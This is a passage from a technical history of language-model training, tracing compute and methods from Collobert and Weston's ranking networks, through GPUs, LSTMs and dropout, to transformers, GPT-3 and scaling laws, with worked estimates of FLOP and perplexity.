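Collobert, Weston and colleagues (2011), in *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch*, did not need probabilities either, because they wanted word vectors that would help with tasks such as labelling parts of speech and finding names, for which hand-labelled text was scarce. They trained a network on about 852 million words of unlabelled text, three times as many as in Goodman's corpus.

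Their method, which Collobert and Weston had introduced in 2008, gives a single score to a whole stretch of text. The program replaces the middle word with a random one and trains the network to score the real version at least 1 point higher than the altered one:

error = max(0, 1 − score of real text + score of altered text)

If the real text scores 2.3 and the altered text 0.8, the error is zero and the weights stay the same. If the altered text scores 1.9, the error is 0.6, and training pushes the two scores apart. Each comparison takes two passes through the network, regardless of vocabulary size. Because the method produces no probabilities, the network has no perplexity and is not a language model in the strict sense.

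Even so, training took four weeks, followed by another three on a larger collection of text. With runs this long, Collobert and colleagues could not test every combination of settings, so they used a process they called "breeding", in which they trained several networks, kept the most successful and used them as starting points for the next round.

### Separating the method from the machine

*Recurrent neural network based language model* compares training times for networks of similar size on about 800,000 words of the Brown corpus. It attributes the first two training times to Bengio and Senécal's work.

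| Version | Training time |
|---|---|
| Basic version | 113 days |
| With importance sampling | 26 hours |
| Mikolov and colleagues' recurrent network | 6 hours |

The drop from 113 days to 26 hours is a 104-fold speed-up, which appears to come almost entirely from the sampling method. The Montreal group mentioned a similar speed-up, a hundredfold, in 2003.

The step from 26 hours to 6 is harder to interpret. Mikolov and colleagues' network was about 450 times faster than the basic version, even though it did not use sampling and still scored its whole output vocabulary. Part of the reason may be that ordinary training of the earlier network required a separate pass for every word in the vocabulary, as Bengio and Senécal wrote. The recurrent network calculated its hidden layer once and used it to score all the words. Merging rare words also made its output layer smaller.

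The rest came from better code and faster processors. Mikolov and colleagues mention only one software speed-up, a library of optimised matrix routines called BLAS, and do not name their processor, so we can only roughly estimate the combined effect. If about 12,000 words remained after merging and training took 10 to 20 epochs, as was usual for these networks, the six-hour run sustained about 3 to 5 billion FLOP/s. This is roughly 50 to 90 times the average speed of each processor in the AP News run.

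Collobert and colleagues made a similar estimate of hardware progress. They remarked that if they had started training ten years earlier, on a computer of that time, the training would only just be nearly finished. Their training took seven weeks, which implies that computers had become about 75 times faster in ten years.

Avoiding the softmax could save just as much computation. A ranking network with 100 hidden units that reads 11 words at a time, each represented by a vector of 50 numbers, does about 110,000 multiplications in its two passes. A softmax over 100,000 words would require about 10 million for each prediction, 90 times as many, and would turn seven weeks of training into about 12 years.

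## 2009 to 2016: graphics processors and trainable recurrent networks

Even with output layers that needed less computation, ordinary processors were slow at the rest of the arithmetic, and recurrent networks were still hard to train. Between 2009 and 2016, researchers moved neural networks onto graphics cards and found a few simple changes that kept recurrent networks stable during training. By 2016, a recurrent network had less than half the perplexity of a five-word n-gram model on a corpus of 800 million words.

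### Why graphics cards suit neural networks

A graphics processor, or GPU, calculates the colours of millions of pixels many times per second, mostly by repeating the same arithmetic. Video game players bought these parallel processors in large numbers, and the sales paid for the chips' development. The neural-network chips of the 1990s had no such market. In 2007, the manufacturer Nvidia released CUDA, which let programmers write general programs for its cards in a version of C. Before that, they usually had to express their calculations as graphics operations.

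Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, used an Nvidia GTX 280, a graphics card for desktop computers. It had 240 small cores and could read about 100 gigabytes per second from its own memory, several times faster than an ordinary processor could read from main memory. Graphics processors devote most of their transistors to arithmetic and few to caches and control, so they are fast only when many cores can do similar work at once. Ordinary processors had by then almost stopped gaining clock speed because they used too much power.

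Memory bandwidth still limits a GPU that processes one example at a time. A bandwidth of 100 gigabytes per second supplies 25 billion four-byte weights per second. With one multiplication and one addition per weight, the GPU can do at most 50 billion FLOP/s, however many cores it has. Raina and colleagues therefore processed examples in batches of 192. The program could then fetch each weight once and use it for all 192 examples, which turned 192 small matrix products into one large one. The timings for their largest network imply about 260 billion FLOP/s. Bengio and colleagues had updated their network's weights after every word, which training in batches does not allow.

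### How much faster the cards were

Raina and colleagues timed their program on restricted Boltzmann machines, two-layer networks that learned patterns in images in these tests. The table shows how long the program took to process a million examples.

| Weights | Dual-core processor | GPU | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 million | 497 seconds | 39 seconds | 12.9 |
| 4.2 million | 2,987 seconds | 184 seconds | 16.2 |
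| 36.9 million | 93,586 seconds | 1,376 seconds | 68.0 |
| 45.1 million | 125,381 seconds | 1,726 seconds | 72.6 |

The larger speed-ups seem to have come more from the ordinary processor's poor performance on large networks than from the GPU's efficiency with large matrices, which was Raina and colleagues' explanation. Between the second network and the fourth, the number of weights rose 11-fold and the GPU's time 9-fold, but the processor's time rose 42-fold. A 13- to 16-fold speed-up is therefore probably a better guide to how the chips compared when both were working well.

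Histories of the subject often give a different pair of figures. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) says that GPUs at first made deep learning 5 to 15 times faster, and more than 35 times faster by 2012. The range of 5 to 15 comes from Raina and colleagues' paper, but it applies to sparse coding, a method that describes each image as a combination of a few learned patterns. For the figure of 35, Thompson and colleagues cite a 2017 Nvidia guide to the P100, a chip released in 2016, so the date of 2012 is doubtful.

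In *Scaling Recurrent Neural Network Language Models*, Williams, Prasad and colleagues (2015) found that a GTX Titan card trained recurrent language models 100 times as fast as Mikolov's program did on one core of a 3.4 GHz Intel i7, when the networks had more than 1,024 hidden units. A program that used all the processor's cores would have narrowed the gap.

The alternative was to use many ordinary processors. In *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, Ranzato, Monga and colleagues (2012) trained an image network with a billion connections for three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 cores. Few research groups had a cluster like that, but most could afford a graphics card.

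### A recurrent network in a speech recogniser

Recurrent language models had already produced good results without such hardware. *Recurrent neural network based language model* used an Elman network with a softmax output. Mikolov and colleagues simplified training by treating the previous hidden state as a fixed input when they updated the weights at each word, so they did not propagate errors back through earlier steps. This avoided unstable gradients, but training did not directly correct the network for failing to store information it would need later.

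They tested it on recordings of people reading from the *Wall Street Journal*. An existing recogniser produced its 100 best guesses for each sentence, and they then used the language models to choose among them. The network was slow, but this was tolerable because it had to score only these candidates. In each test, the mixed model weighted the network's probabilities at 0.75 and those of a five-word Kneser–Ney model at 0.25.

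| Training words | Hidden units | Perplexity, n-gram model | Perplexity, mixed | Reduction | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 90 | 336 | 271 | 19% | 16.4% → 15.4% |
| 1 million | 90 | 287 | 225 | 22% | 15.1% → 14.0% |
| 6.4 million | 250 | 221 | 156 | 29% | 13.5% → 11.7% |

Goodman had found the opposite in 2001, when more text reduced the advantage of elaborate n-gram models. Mikolov and colleagues concluded that more data alone might bring still larger gains. But the last network was also larger. They had also trained a 90-unit network on the same 6.4 million words, with a slightly different treatment of rare words, and it reduced the mixed perplexity by only 22%, to 173, the same percentage reduction as with a million words. The extra gain therefore seems to have come from the larger network. A bigger corpus would have needed a bigger network, and training time grows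 with both.

Training was so slow that the recurrent networks used only 6.4 million of the corpus's 37 million words, and the most complex models still took several weeks. An n-gram model trained on all 37 million words had a word error rate of 17.2% on the final test. Adding three of the networks to it reduced the rate to 15.5%.

In a second experiment, on recordings of meetings, a network trained on 5.4 million words of transcribed speech had a word error rate of 24.2%. A large n-gram model trained on well over a billion words had nearly the same rate, 24.1%. Part of the network's success came from the choice of training text, since an n-gram model trained on the same 5.4 million words had an error rate of 25.7%. Combining the large n-gram model with three networks that kept learning during the test lowered the rate to 22.8%.

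### Five days on eight graphics cards

Sutskever, Martens and Hinton (2011), in *Generating Text with Recurrent Neural Networks*, worked on the harder problem of sending a training signal through hundreds of steps. Their network predicted text one character at a time from a set of 86, which kept the output layer small. It had 1,500 hidden units and 4.9 million weights.

They also let each new character determine which weights carried the old hidden state forward. In an ordinary recurrent network, the character only adds something to that state. After "fix" or "break", for example, an "i" probably begins the ending "ing", but only because the earlier letters could be the stem of a verb. The network had to respond to the combination, which is easier if the "i" can change how the network processes the stored information.

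Sutskever and colleagues trained it with a second-order method called Hessian-free optimisation. Gradient descent uses only the slope of the error. A second-order method also uses the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, and in the simplest case it moves a weight by

step = −slope ÷ curvature

Suppose one weight has a slope of 1 and a curvature of 10, and another has a slope of 0.001 and a curvature of 0.0001. A second-order method divides slope by curvature, so it moves the first weight by 0.1 and the second by 10. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 also moves the first weight by 0.1, but it moves the second by only 0.0001, which is 100,000 times too little. Signals from distant inputs often have small slopes and small curvatures like the second weight's, so dividing by the curvature can restore them.

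For a network with 4.9 million weights, the curvature is a matrix of about 24 trillion numbers, far too many to store. The Hessian-free method calculates only the product of this matrix and a given list of numbers, which takes about as much computation as a gradient. It finds a good step by repeating this calculation up to 150 times. Sutskever and colleagues took 160 such steps. Each gradient covered 12 million characters, and each curvature calculation covered 600,000. Training took five days on eight GPUs.

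If a curvature calculation takes as much computation per character as a gradient, the run took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, more than 100 times as much as the AP News run of 2003. Each card averaged about 140 billion FLOP/s, roughly 2,400 times the rate of each of the Montreal group's processors.

They trained three networks, each on about 90 million characters from a different source (Wikipedia, the *New York Times* or machine-learning papers), and compared the networks with two other programs on new text.

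| Text | Sequence memoizer, bits per character | PAQ, bits per character | Recurrent network, bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.66 | 1.51 | 1.60 |
| *New York Times* | 1.49 | 1.38 | 1.48 |
| Machine-learning papers | 1.33 | 1.22 | 1.31 |

The network narrowly beat the sequence memoizer, a statistical model that combines evidence from contexts of every length. It lost clearly to PAQ, a later compressor by Mahoney that used a small neural network to combine many simpler models. But the text the recurrent network generated was mostly grammatical, though meaningless, and it closed parentheses it had opened 30 characters earlier. An n-gram model would have to count 31-character sequences to do that. Sutskever and colleagues thought a network with millions of units and billions of connections might produce much better results, but it would need considerably more computing power.

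The optimiser used computing power inefficiently. By the estimate above, almost 90% of the computation went into calculating curvature. With the same amount of computation, ordinary gradient descent could have made about 180 passes through the training text. Its simplicity was also a major advantage, provided that someone could stop it from failing on recurrent networks.

### Simpler ways to keep training stable

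One failure was the exploding gradient. In a network with a single unit, no squeezing curve and a starting state of 1, where each step multiplies the state by a weight w, the state after 50 steps is w⁵⁰. Its slope with respect to w is 50 × w⁴⁹, which is about 0.3 at w = 0.9 but about 5,300 at w = 1.1. A learning rate that suits w = 0.9 would change the weight far too much at w = 1.1, and a single bad step could undo days of training.

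Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, described a remedy, gradient clipping, which Mikolov had already used in a slightly different form. The program treats the whole gradient as an arrow and measures its length. If the length exceeds a threshold, it shrinks the arrow to the threshold without changing its direction:

new gradient = gradient × threshold ÷ length

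A gradient of (30, 40) has a length of 50, so with a threshold of 5 it becomes (3, 4). The step still goes downhill, but the weights move only a short distance. Rescaling the gradient takes only a few lines of code and very little computation.

In a test of character prediction on the Penn Treebank, clipping reduced the error on new text from 1.50 to 1.42 bits per character. The error on the training text also fell, from 1.46 to 1.34, which shows that clipping helped the network learn rather than preventing overfitting. Adding a penalty that pushed the factor multiplying the gradient at each step back in time towards 1 reduced the error on new text to 1.41, matching a network trained with the Hessian-free method.

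Clipping does not stop a signal from fading. On an artificial task that required remembering the order of two symbols, gradient descent failed on sequences longer than 20 steps, with or without clipping. When Pascanu and colleagues combined clipping with the penalty, they succeeded every time on sequences of up to 200 steps. Language modellers mostly used the LSTM instead of the penalty to keep the signal from fading, and used clipping to control the exploding gradients that the LSTM's memory cells did not prevent.

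Better starting weights prevented a different failure, in which a network loses its signal from the start because its weights are too small or too large. Sutskever and colleagues started each unit with only 15 nonzero connections to keep its total input moderate even in a large network.

In an LSTM, the starting value of one gate matters a great deal. Later versions of the cell have a forget gate, which multiplies the old contents at each step:

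cell(t) = forget gate(t) × cell(t − 1) + input gate(t) × new value(t)

A forget gate whose weighted sum is zero has a value of 0.5. After 20 steps at that value, about a millionth of the cell's contents would be left, and the training signal along this path would shrink just as much. A starting bias of 1 raises the gate to 0.73, which leaves about 0.2%, or 2,000 times as much. The network can then learn when to keep information and when to forget it.

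Momentum helps when gradient descent zigzags across a steep direction and hardly moves along a shallow one. The program keeps a running total of past gradients and uses it in place of the latest one:

velocity = 0.9 × previous velocity + gradient

Momentum builds up a gradient that keeps pointing the same way to as much as ten times its size, and shrinks one that changes sign at every step to about half. This gives some of the benefit of using curvature with almost no extra computation. In his 2013 thesis, Sutskever reported that momentum and well-chosen starting weights let gradient descent learn long dependencies in ordinary recurrent networks. The largest text models of the next few years used related methods, rmsprop and AdaGrad, which adjust the step size for each weight according to its past gradients.

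### Dropout and larger LSTMs

These changes made it possible to fit a large recurrent network to its training text, but memorisation then became a problem on small corpora. A network with tens of millions of weights can largely memorise the 929,000 training words of the Penn Treebank.

Dropout was already the most successful remedy for overfitting in networks without recurrence. At each training step, the program sets the values of a random share of the units to zero, so the network cannot rely on a particular combination of units that happened to fit a few sentences. After training, the network uses all its units.

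Dropout had done more harm than good in recurrent networks. *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) lists several earlier attempts in which noise in the recurrent connections made the network unstable or disrupted its memory. If dropout removes half the values at each step, information passing through one unit has about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving 20 steps.

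Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals (2014), in *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization*, applied dropout only to the connections that run from one layer to the next, not to those that run from one time step to the next. In a two-layer LSTM, information then passes through dropout three times, no matter how long the network stores it. (Another group had independently used the same method for handwriting recognition.)

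| LSTM | Units per layer | Test perplexity | Training time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without dropout | 200 | 114.5 | 2 to 3 hours |
| With dropout, medium | 650 | 82.7 | half a day |
| With dropout, large | 1,500 | 78.4 | one day |

Without dropout, 200 units per layer gave the best result because larger networks overfitted. Dropout's main benefit was to make the larger networks worth training. Averaging the predictions of ten small LSTMs without dropout achieved much of the same gain, with a perplexity of 80.0. Two years earlier, Mnih and Teh's networks, which used only the two previous words, had reached 159 on the same corpus.

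The large LSTM had about 66 million weights, 51 million of which took part in multiplications. Training it for 55 epochs required about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, almost four times as much as the AP News run, and took one day on one Nvidia K20 card. The output layer accounted for only 29% of the multiplications, even though Zaremba and colleagues scored all 10,000 words in the vocabulary.

### A billion words

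Larger experiments used the One Billion Word Benchmark, a public collection with about 800 million words of training text and a vocabulary of almost 800,000. It was medium-sized for n-gram models but very large for neural networks.

Williams and colleagues trained ordinary recurrent networks, not LSTMs, and kept the method simple to save memory on the graphics card. They limited the networks' vocabulary to 64,000 words and mixed the networks with an n-gram model that covered the rest. In *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (2016), Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues trained LSTMs on the full vocabulary, using gradient clipping, dropout and a forget-gate bias of 1.

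| Model | Weights | Hardware | Training time | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-word Kneser–Ney | 1.74 billion | Not listed | 30 minutes | 66.9 |
| Recurrent, 128 units, mixed | 16 million | GTX Titan | 6 hours | 60.8 |
| Recurrent, 1,024 units, mixed | 132 million | GTX Titan | 2 days | 48.9 |
| Recurrent, 4,096 units, mixed | 541 million | GTX Titan | 14 days | 42.4 |
| LSTM, 2,048 units | 830 million | 32 K40 cards | 34 hours | 43.7 |
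| Best LSTM, two layers of 8,192 units | 1.04 billion | 32 K40 cards | 3 weeks | 30.0 |

Each time Williams and colleagues doubled the number of hidden units, perplexity fell by 6% to 8%. The largest network had 30% lower perplexity than the smallest but took 57 times as long to train. At the speed of Mikolov's single-core program, training it would have taken almost four years.

N-gram models had little left to gain from more text. On another test, Williams and colleagues extrapolated the results of five-word models trained on up to 8 billion words and estimated that more text would never bring the models' perplexity below about 73. A recurrent network with 8,192 units had already reached 57.5 after training on a billion words. The estimate of 73 depends on the curve they fitted. Size was also a problem, since the n-gram model trained on 8 billion words took up 69 gigabytes even in a compact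 format, too much for most speech recognisers.

Jozefowicz and colleagues' best network no longer needed to be combined with an n-gram model. Adding one to a group of ten LSTMs reduced perplexity only from 26.1 to 25.1. The LSTM's advantage was largest for rare words, which systems with short lists had left to n-gram counts. Several changes contributed to the result. Dropout reduced one large LSTM's perplexity from 37.9 to 32.2, and replacing an LSTM with an ordinary recurrent network of similar size raised perplexity by about 5 points. Importance sampling, which had failed in Mnih and Teh's experiments, worked well with 8,192 sampled words and reduced the output layer's computation by a factor of about 100.

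The 2,048-unit LSTM took about 40 minutes per epoch, which implies that each card sustained roughly 850 billion FLOP/s. At that speed, the best network's three-week run took about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, some 12,000 times as much as the AP News run. The AP News run also lasted three weeks and used more processors, 40 instead of 32.

### One word after another

More processors helped less with the recurrent part of the network, because its state at each word depends on its state at the previous word. The network cannot calculate its state at the tenth word until it has finished the ninth, however many processors it runs on.

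Researchers kept their GPUs busy by processing many texts in parallel. Jozefowicz and colleagues processed 20 words from each of 128 streams of text before each weight update, 2,560 words in all. The output layer could score all 2,560 in one large matrix multiplication because the hidden states had already been computed, but the recurrent connections needed 20 successive multiplications, each covering only 128 words. *TensorFlow* (2016), which describes the software they used, reports a related limit in another experiment, where adding machines to share the output layer's work eventually stopped increasing training speed because the LSTM calculations took up most of the time.

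Larger batches make each multiplication bigger, but they use more memory and allow fewer updates for the same amount of text. Jozefowicz and colleagues cut the text into short pieces and carried the hidden state from one piece to the next, but the training signal stopped after 20 steps, so the network received no direct correction for forgetting anything earlier. This probably mattered little on their benchmark, which consists of sentences in random order. Learning directly from a dependency across 1,000 words would take 1,000 steps forward and 1,000 back, one at a time.

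## 2017 to 2020: the transformer and training at scale

The transformer removed the recurrent connections that had forced networks to process a text one word at a time, so it could use graphics processors much more fully during training. Between 2018 and 2020, OpenAI trained three increasingly large language models with this design. Training the last one took about 75 million times as much computation as the AP News run of 2003.

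### Attention

Attention passes information directly from one word to another, so a hidden state does not have to carry it across all the words in between. Gundersen points out that attention already existed in 2017 and that researchers had mostly added it to recurrent networks. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) built a translation network that used attention and no recurrence.

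An attention layer calculates three lists of numbers from each token's vector, using a separate set of learned weights for each list. The query encodes what to search for, the key encodes what a search should match, and the value contains the information to pass on. In matrix form, with one row per token,

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ ÷ √d) V

where d is the length of a query or key. The product QKᵀ compares every query with every key by multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. The softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to one, and the layer uses the weights to average the values. Dividing by √d keeps the scores moderate, because very large scores would leave the softmax with almost no gradient.

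In the sentence "The dogs that the man left at the gate were barking", the network has to predict "were" rather than "was" after "gate". This example assumes that queries and keys have four numbers each, that 1 means plural and −1 means singular, and that only three of the words matter.

| Word | Score against the query from "gate" | Score ÷ √4 | Exponential | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
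| dogs | 8 | 4 | 54.6 | 0.91 | 1 |
| man | 2 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.045 | −1 |
| gate | 2 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.045 | −1 |

The weighted average is 0.82, which is strongly plural. A recurrent network would have had to preserve this information through seven words.

Vaswani and colleagues' standard model made eight such comparisons side by side in each layer, with queries of 64 numbers, so that different comparisons could specialise in different relationships. After each attention layer, a small ordinary network processed every token separately. Averaging does not account for word order, so the model also added numbers representing each word's position to its vector.

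In a language model, a mask sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. Without it, the network could copy the word it was supposed to predict.

The training signal from "were" can reach "dogs" in one step, and would do so even if the two were 1,000 words apart. The signal still has to pass through the stack of layers, but each layer adds its result to its input. This gives the signal a path much like the one through an LSTM's memory cell, where new information is also added to the old value.

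### A thousand tokens at once

The whole text is available during training, so a transformer can calculate its predictions for every position at the same time. In Vaswani and colleagues' comparison, the amount of computation grows as n × d² for a recurrent layer and n² × d for an attention layer, where n is the number of tokens and d is the length of the vectors.

For a more exact comparison, we can count every multiplication for a text of 1,000 tokens with vectors of 512 numbers. A simple recurrent layer has two weight matrices of 512 × 512, and an LSTM with a forget gate has eight. An attention layer has four, for the queries, keys, values and output, and also compares the tokens and averages the values.

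| Layer | Multiplications, forward pass | Steps that must run one after another |
|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent | 0.5 billion | 1,000 |
| LSTM | 2.1 billion | 1,000 |
| Attention | 2.1 billion | About 4 |

The attention layer does as much arithmetic as the LSTM, but it takes only four successive steps, however long the text is. For 10,000 tokens, however, it would need about five times as many multiplications as the LSTM, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length.

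The large savings came from reusing weights after fetching them from memory. At each step, a recurrent layer uses its recurrent weights only once per text, while an attention layer can fetch a weight once and use it for all 1,000 tokens. On the graphics card Raina and colleagues used in 2009, memory bandwidth limited a program that used each weight once per fetch to 50 billion FLOP/s. With 1,000 uses per fetch, the bandwidth would have allowed 50 trillion FLOP/s, far more than the card could calculate.

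A recurrent network gets this reuse only by processing many texts in parallel. The transformer has its advantage only in training or when reading existing text. It must generate new text one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it.

Vaswani and colleagues trained their standard model in 12 hours on eight Nvidia P100 cards. It scored 27.3 on an English-to-German translation test that measures overlap with human translations. The best earlier result was 26.4, from a group of networks that took about 23 times as much compute to train. A larger transformer scored 28.4 after three and a half days of training.

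### Word pieces and the output layer

Transformers usually predict word pieces, a compromise between words and characters. Splitting text into characters makes the sequence several times longer, while a vocabulary of whole words is huge and still lacks many names and misspellings.

Radford, Wu and colleagues built GPT-2's vocabulary with a method called byte-pair encoding, which they describe in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019). The method starts with the 256 possible bytes, finds the most common pair of neighbouring tokens in a sample of text, adds that pair as a new token, and repeats. It might first join "t" and "h", and later "th" and "e". After about 50,000 rounds, common words are single tokens and a rare surname is split into several. Without restrictions, the method wasted tokens on "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?", so Radford and colleagues blocked most merges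 between letters and punctuation.

GPT-2's vocabulary could represent any text with 50,257 tokens, whereas the One Billion Word Benchmark had a vocabulary of almost 800,000 words. Earlier networks had left rare words to n-gram counts or merged them into a single output.

The output layer also became a smaller part of the network, because the rest grew faster. According to Kaplan and colleagues, the layers of a standard transformer have about 12 × number of layers × width² weights, where width is the length of the vectors. The output layer scores the possible next tokens using a table of vocabulary × width weights, which the network also uses to look up its input tokens. Doubling the width therefore doubles the table but quadruples the rest of the network.

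| Model | Layers | Width | Token table | Table's share of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest version of GPT-2 | 12 | 768 | 39 million | 31% |
| GPT-2 | 48 | 1,600 | 80 million | 5% |
| GPT-3 | 96 | 12,288 | 618 million | 0.4% |

In the Montreal network of 2003, 99.7% of the multiplications were in the output layer. In GPT-2, that share was about 5%, so the methods researchers had developed over the previous decade to speed up the softmax were no longer worth using.

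### GPT, GPT-2 and GPT-3

In 2018, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, trained a transformer called GPT to predict text, then fine-tuned it by training it further on labelled examples of a particular task, such as answering questions. Collobert and colleagues had transferred mainly word vectors to other tasks, but Radford and colleagues transferred the whole network, so a task no longer needed its own network design.

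The 2018 GPT model was trained on more than 7,000 unpublished books, about 800 million words in total, according to two sets of notes on its paper, *GPT* (2018) and *GPT-1*. The network had 117 million weights. At 1.4 tokens per word, each pass through the books took about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights and could do some tasks without fine-tuning. Radford and colleagues reasoned that web pages contain many natural demonstrations of tasks, such as a French sentence followed by its English translation, and that a good enough predictor would have to learn such tasks to predict the text. GPT-2 matched or beat three of four earlier systems at answering questions about a given document, though those systems had trained on more than 127,000 example questions.

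GPT-2 beat the best published results on seven of eight language modelling tests without training on any of them. On the Penn Treebank it had a perplexity of 35.8, compared with 78.4 for the large LSTM that Zaremba and colleagues had trained on that corpus in 2014. To make the figures comparable, Radford and colleagues averaged over words, not word pieces. The exception was the One Billion Word Benchmark, where GPT-2's perplexity of 42.2 was worse than that of Jozefowicz and colleagues' LSTM. The benchmark's sentences are shuffled, which makes a long context useless.

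OpenAI did not report training compute in the GPT-2 paper. Kaplan and colleagues usually trained their models on 131 billion tokens, counting repeats. Training a model of GPT-2's size on that many tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights trained on 300 billion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, the training comes to 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on GPT-3 written soon after its release, gives 3,640 petaflop/s-days, almost exactly the same amount, and cites an estimated cost of about $5 million.

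GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its input, with no change to its weights. In the LAMBADA test, a model must predict the last word of a passage that people can complete only if they have read at least 50 tokens of context. GPT-2 got 63% right with a filter that removed unsuitable words. GPT-3 got 76% without examples and 86% with them, partly because the examples showed that the answer had to be a single final word.

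GPT-3's results on factual questions were mixed. When given examples, it correctly answered 71% of the questions in one collection, well above the score of a fine-tuned model with 11 billion weights. In another collection it answered 30% correctly, while a fine-tuned model, also with 11 billion weights, answered 37%.

Brown and colleagues tried to remove test questions from the training text, but a bug left some in, and they could not afford to retrain the model. Instead, they estimated the effect on each test and found that it was usually small.

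### Text from the web

GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens are about 210 billion words, roughly 750 times the corpus of business news that Goodman used in 2001. A large model also needs a lot of different text to avoid overfitting. By Kaplan and colleagues' rule of thumb, a model with 1.5 billion weights needs about 30 billion distinct tokens if training continues until the model stops improving, and English Wikipedia had only 3 billion.

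Only the web could supply so much text in electronic form. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, contained nearly a trillion words, but Radford and colleagues found much of it unintelligible. Paying people to sort it would have been far too expensive, so they relied on votes that users of Reddit, a discussion site, had already cast. They collected the pages behind 45 million links from posts that scored at least 3. After they removed duplicates, the collection had about 8 million documents and 40 gigabytes of text.

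Training GPT-3 required more text than the pages linked from Reddit could provide. Brown and colleagues took 45 terabytes of compressed Common Crawl text from 2016 to 2019, kept pages that resembled collections known to be high quality, and removed near-duplicates. This left 570 gigabytes, a little over 1% of the original figure.

| Source | Tokens available | Share of training | Times used |
|---|---|---|---|
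| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 billion | 60% | 0.44 |
| Pages linked from Reddit, extended | 19 billion | 22% | 2.9 |
| First book collection | 12 billion | 8% | 1.9 |
| Second book collection | 55 billion | 8% | 0.43 |
| English Wikipedia | 3 billion | 3% | 3.4 |

Brown and colleagues repeated the better sources and used less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text. The two book collections also came from the internet. In the 1990s, a research group with a fast enough computer would still have lacked the text to train such a model.

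### Predicting a result from smaller runs

Researchers had tried to predict the results of expensive training long before the transformer. In 1993, Corinna Cortes and colleagues at Bell Labs were working with image classifiers that could take up to three weeks to train on 60,000 examples. To save time, people compared designs on a small part of the data, but the winner there was not always the best on the full set. In *Learning Curves: Asymptotic Values and Rate of Convergence*, the Bell Labs group fitted a power law to the errors from small training sets and used it to estimate the error on a large one:

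error = floor + constant ÷ (number of examples)^exponent

Suppose one design has a floor of 1% and a constant of 1, a second has a floor of 3% and a constant of 0.5, and both have an exponent of 0.5. With 400 examples, the second design is slightly better, with an error of 5.5% against 6%. With 60,000 examples, the first has an error of 1.4% and the second 3.2%.

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues fitted similar curves to transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion weights, not counting the token tables. They measured the loss, which is the natural logarithm of the perplexity. Each formula below applies when only one resource is in short supply.

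| Limiting resource | Fitted loss | Effect of doubling the resource |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, N | (8.8 × 10¹³ ÷ N)^0.076 | 5% lower |
| Tokens of training text, D | (5.4 × 10¹³ ÷ D)^0.095 | 6% lower |
| Compute, C, in petaflop/s-days | (3.1 × 10⁸ ÷ C)^0.050 | 3% lower |

The compute formula assumes that the model is the best size for the budget. Ten times as much compute lowers the loss by 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. The network's shape mattered little. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a model with GPT-2's 48 layers.

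Kaplan and colleagues also trained LSTMs on the same text with the same context of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of the context as well as transformers of the same size, but fell behind on later tokens. This suggests that transformers were more accurate because they made better use of distant text, an advantage separate from their speed on parallel hardware.

GPT-3 provides a test of the compute formula. Its budget of 3,640 petaflop/s-days gives

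loss = (3.1 × 10⁸ ÷ 3,640)^0.050 = 85,165^0.050 ≈ 1.76

or a perplexity of about 5.8 per token. The formula assumes training in small batches, and the larger batches that keep many processors busy can double the compute for the same result, which would raise the predicted loss to 1.83. Our estimate for a model of GPT-2's size, 14 petaflop/s-days, gives a loss of 2.33 without this correction. A run 260 times larger should therefore reduce the loss by about a quarter.

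Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million weights to 175 billion, and found that the power law held, with only slight deviations, over two more orders of magnitude of compute. The exact loss depends on the text and how it is split into tokens, so the shape of the curve is better evidence than a match to any single value.

The law could not continue forever, because text is not fully predictable and the loss therefore can never reach zero. Kaplan and colleagues also found that their formulas for compute and data contradicted each other at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten, and expected the trend to break at or before that scale. They had no theory that explained the power laws or showed when to trust them.

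### Smaller models and more text

Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any extra compute to train a larger model. For ten times the compute, they recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and the training text only 1.8 times longer. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that the same increase in compute should make both about 3.2 times larger.

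Hoffmann and colleagues traced much of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights. Training usually ends with small changes that lower the model's loss. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same long learning-rate schedule for models of every size and took the results of shorter training from the middle of long runs, before the learning rate had fallen. This made short runs look worse than they would have with a schedule of the right length, which distorted the comparison between model size and training time. Most of the models Kaplan and colleagues trained were also much smaller.

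Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula with a floor, like the one from 1993:

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

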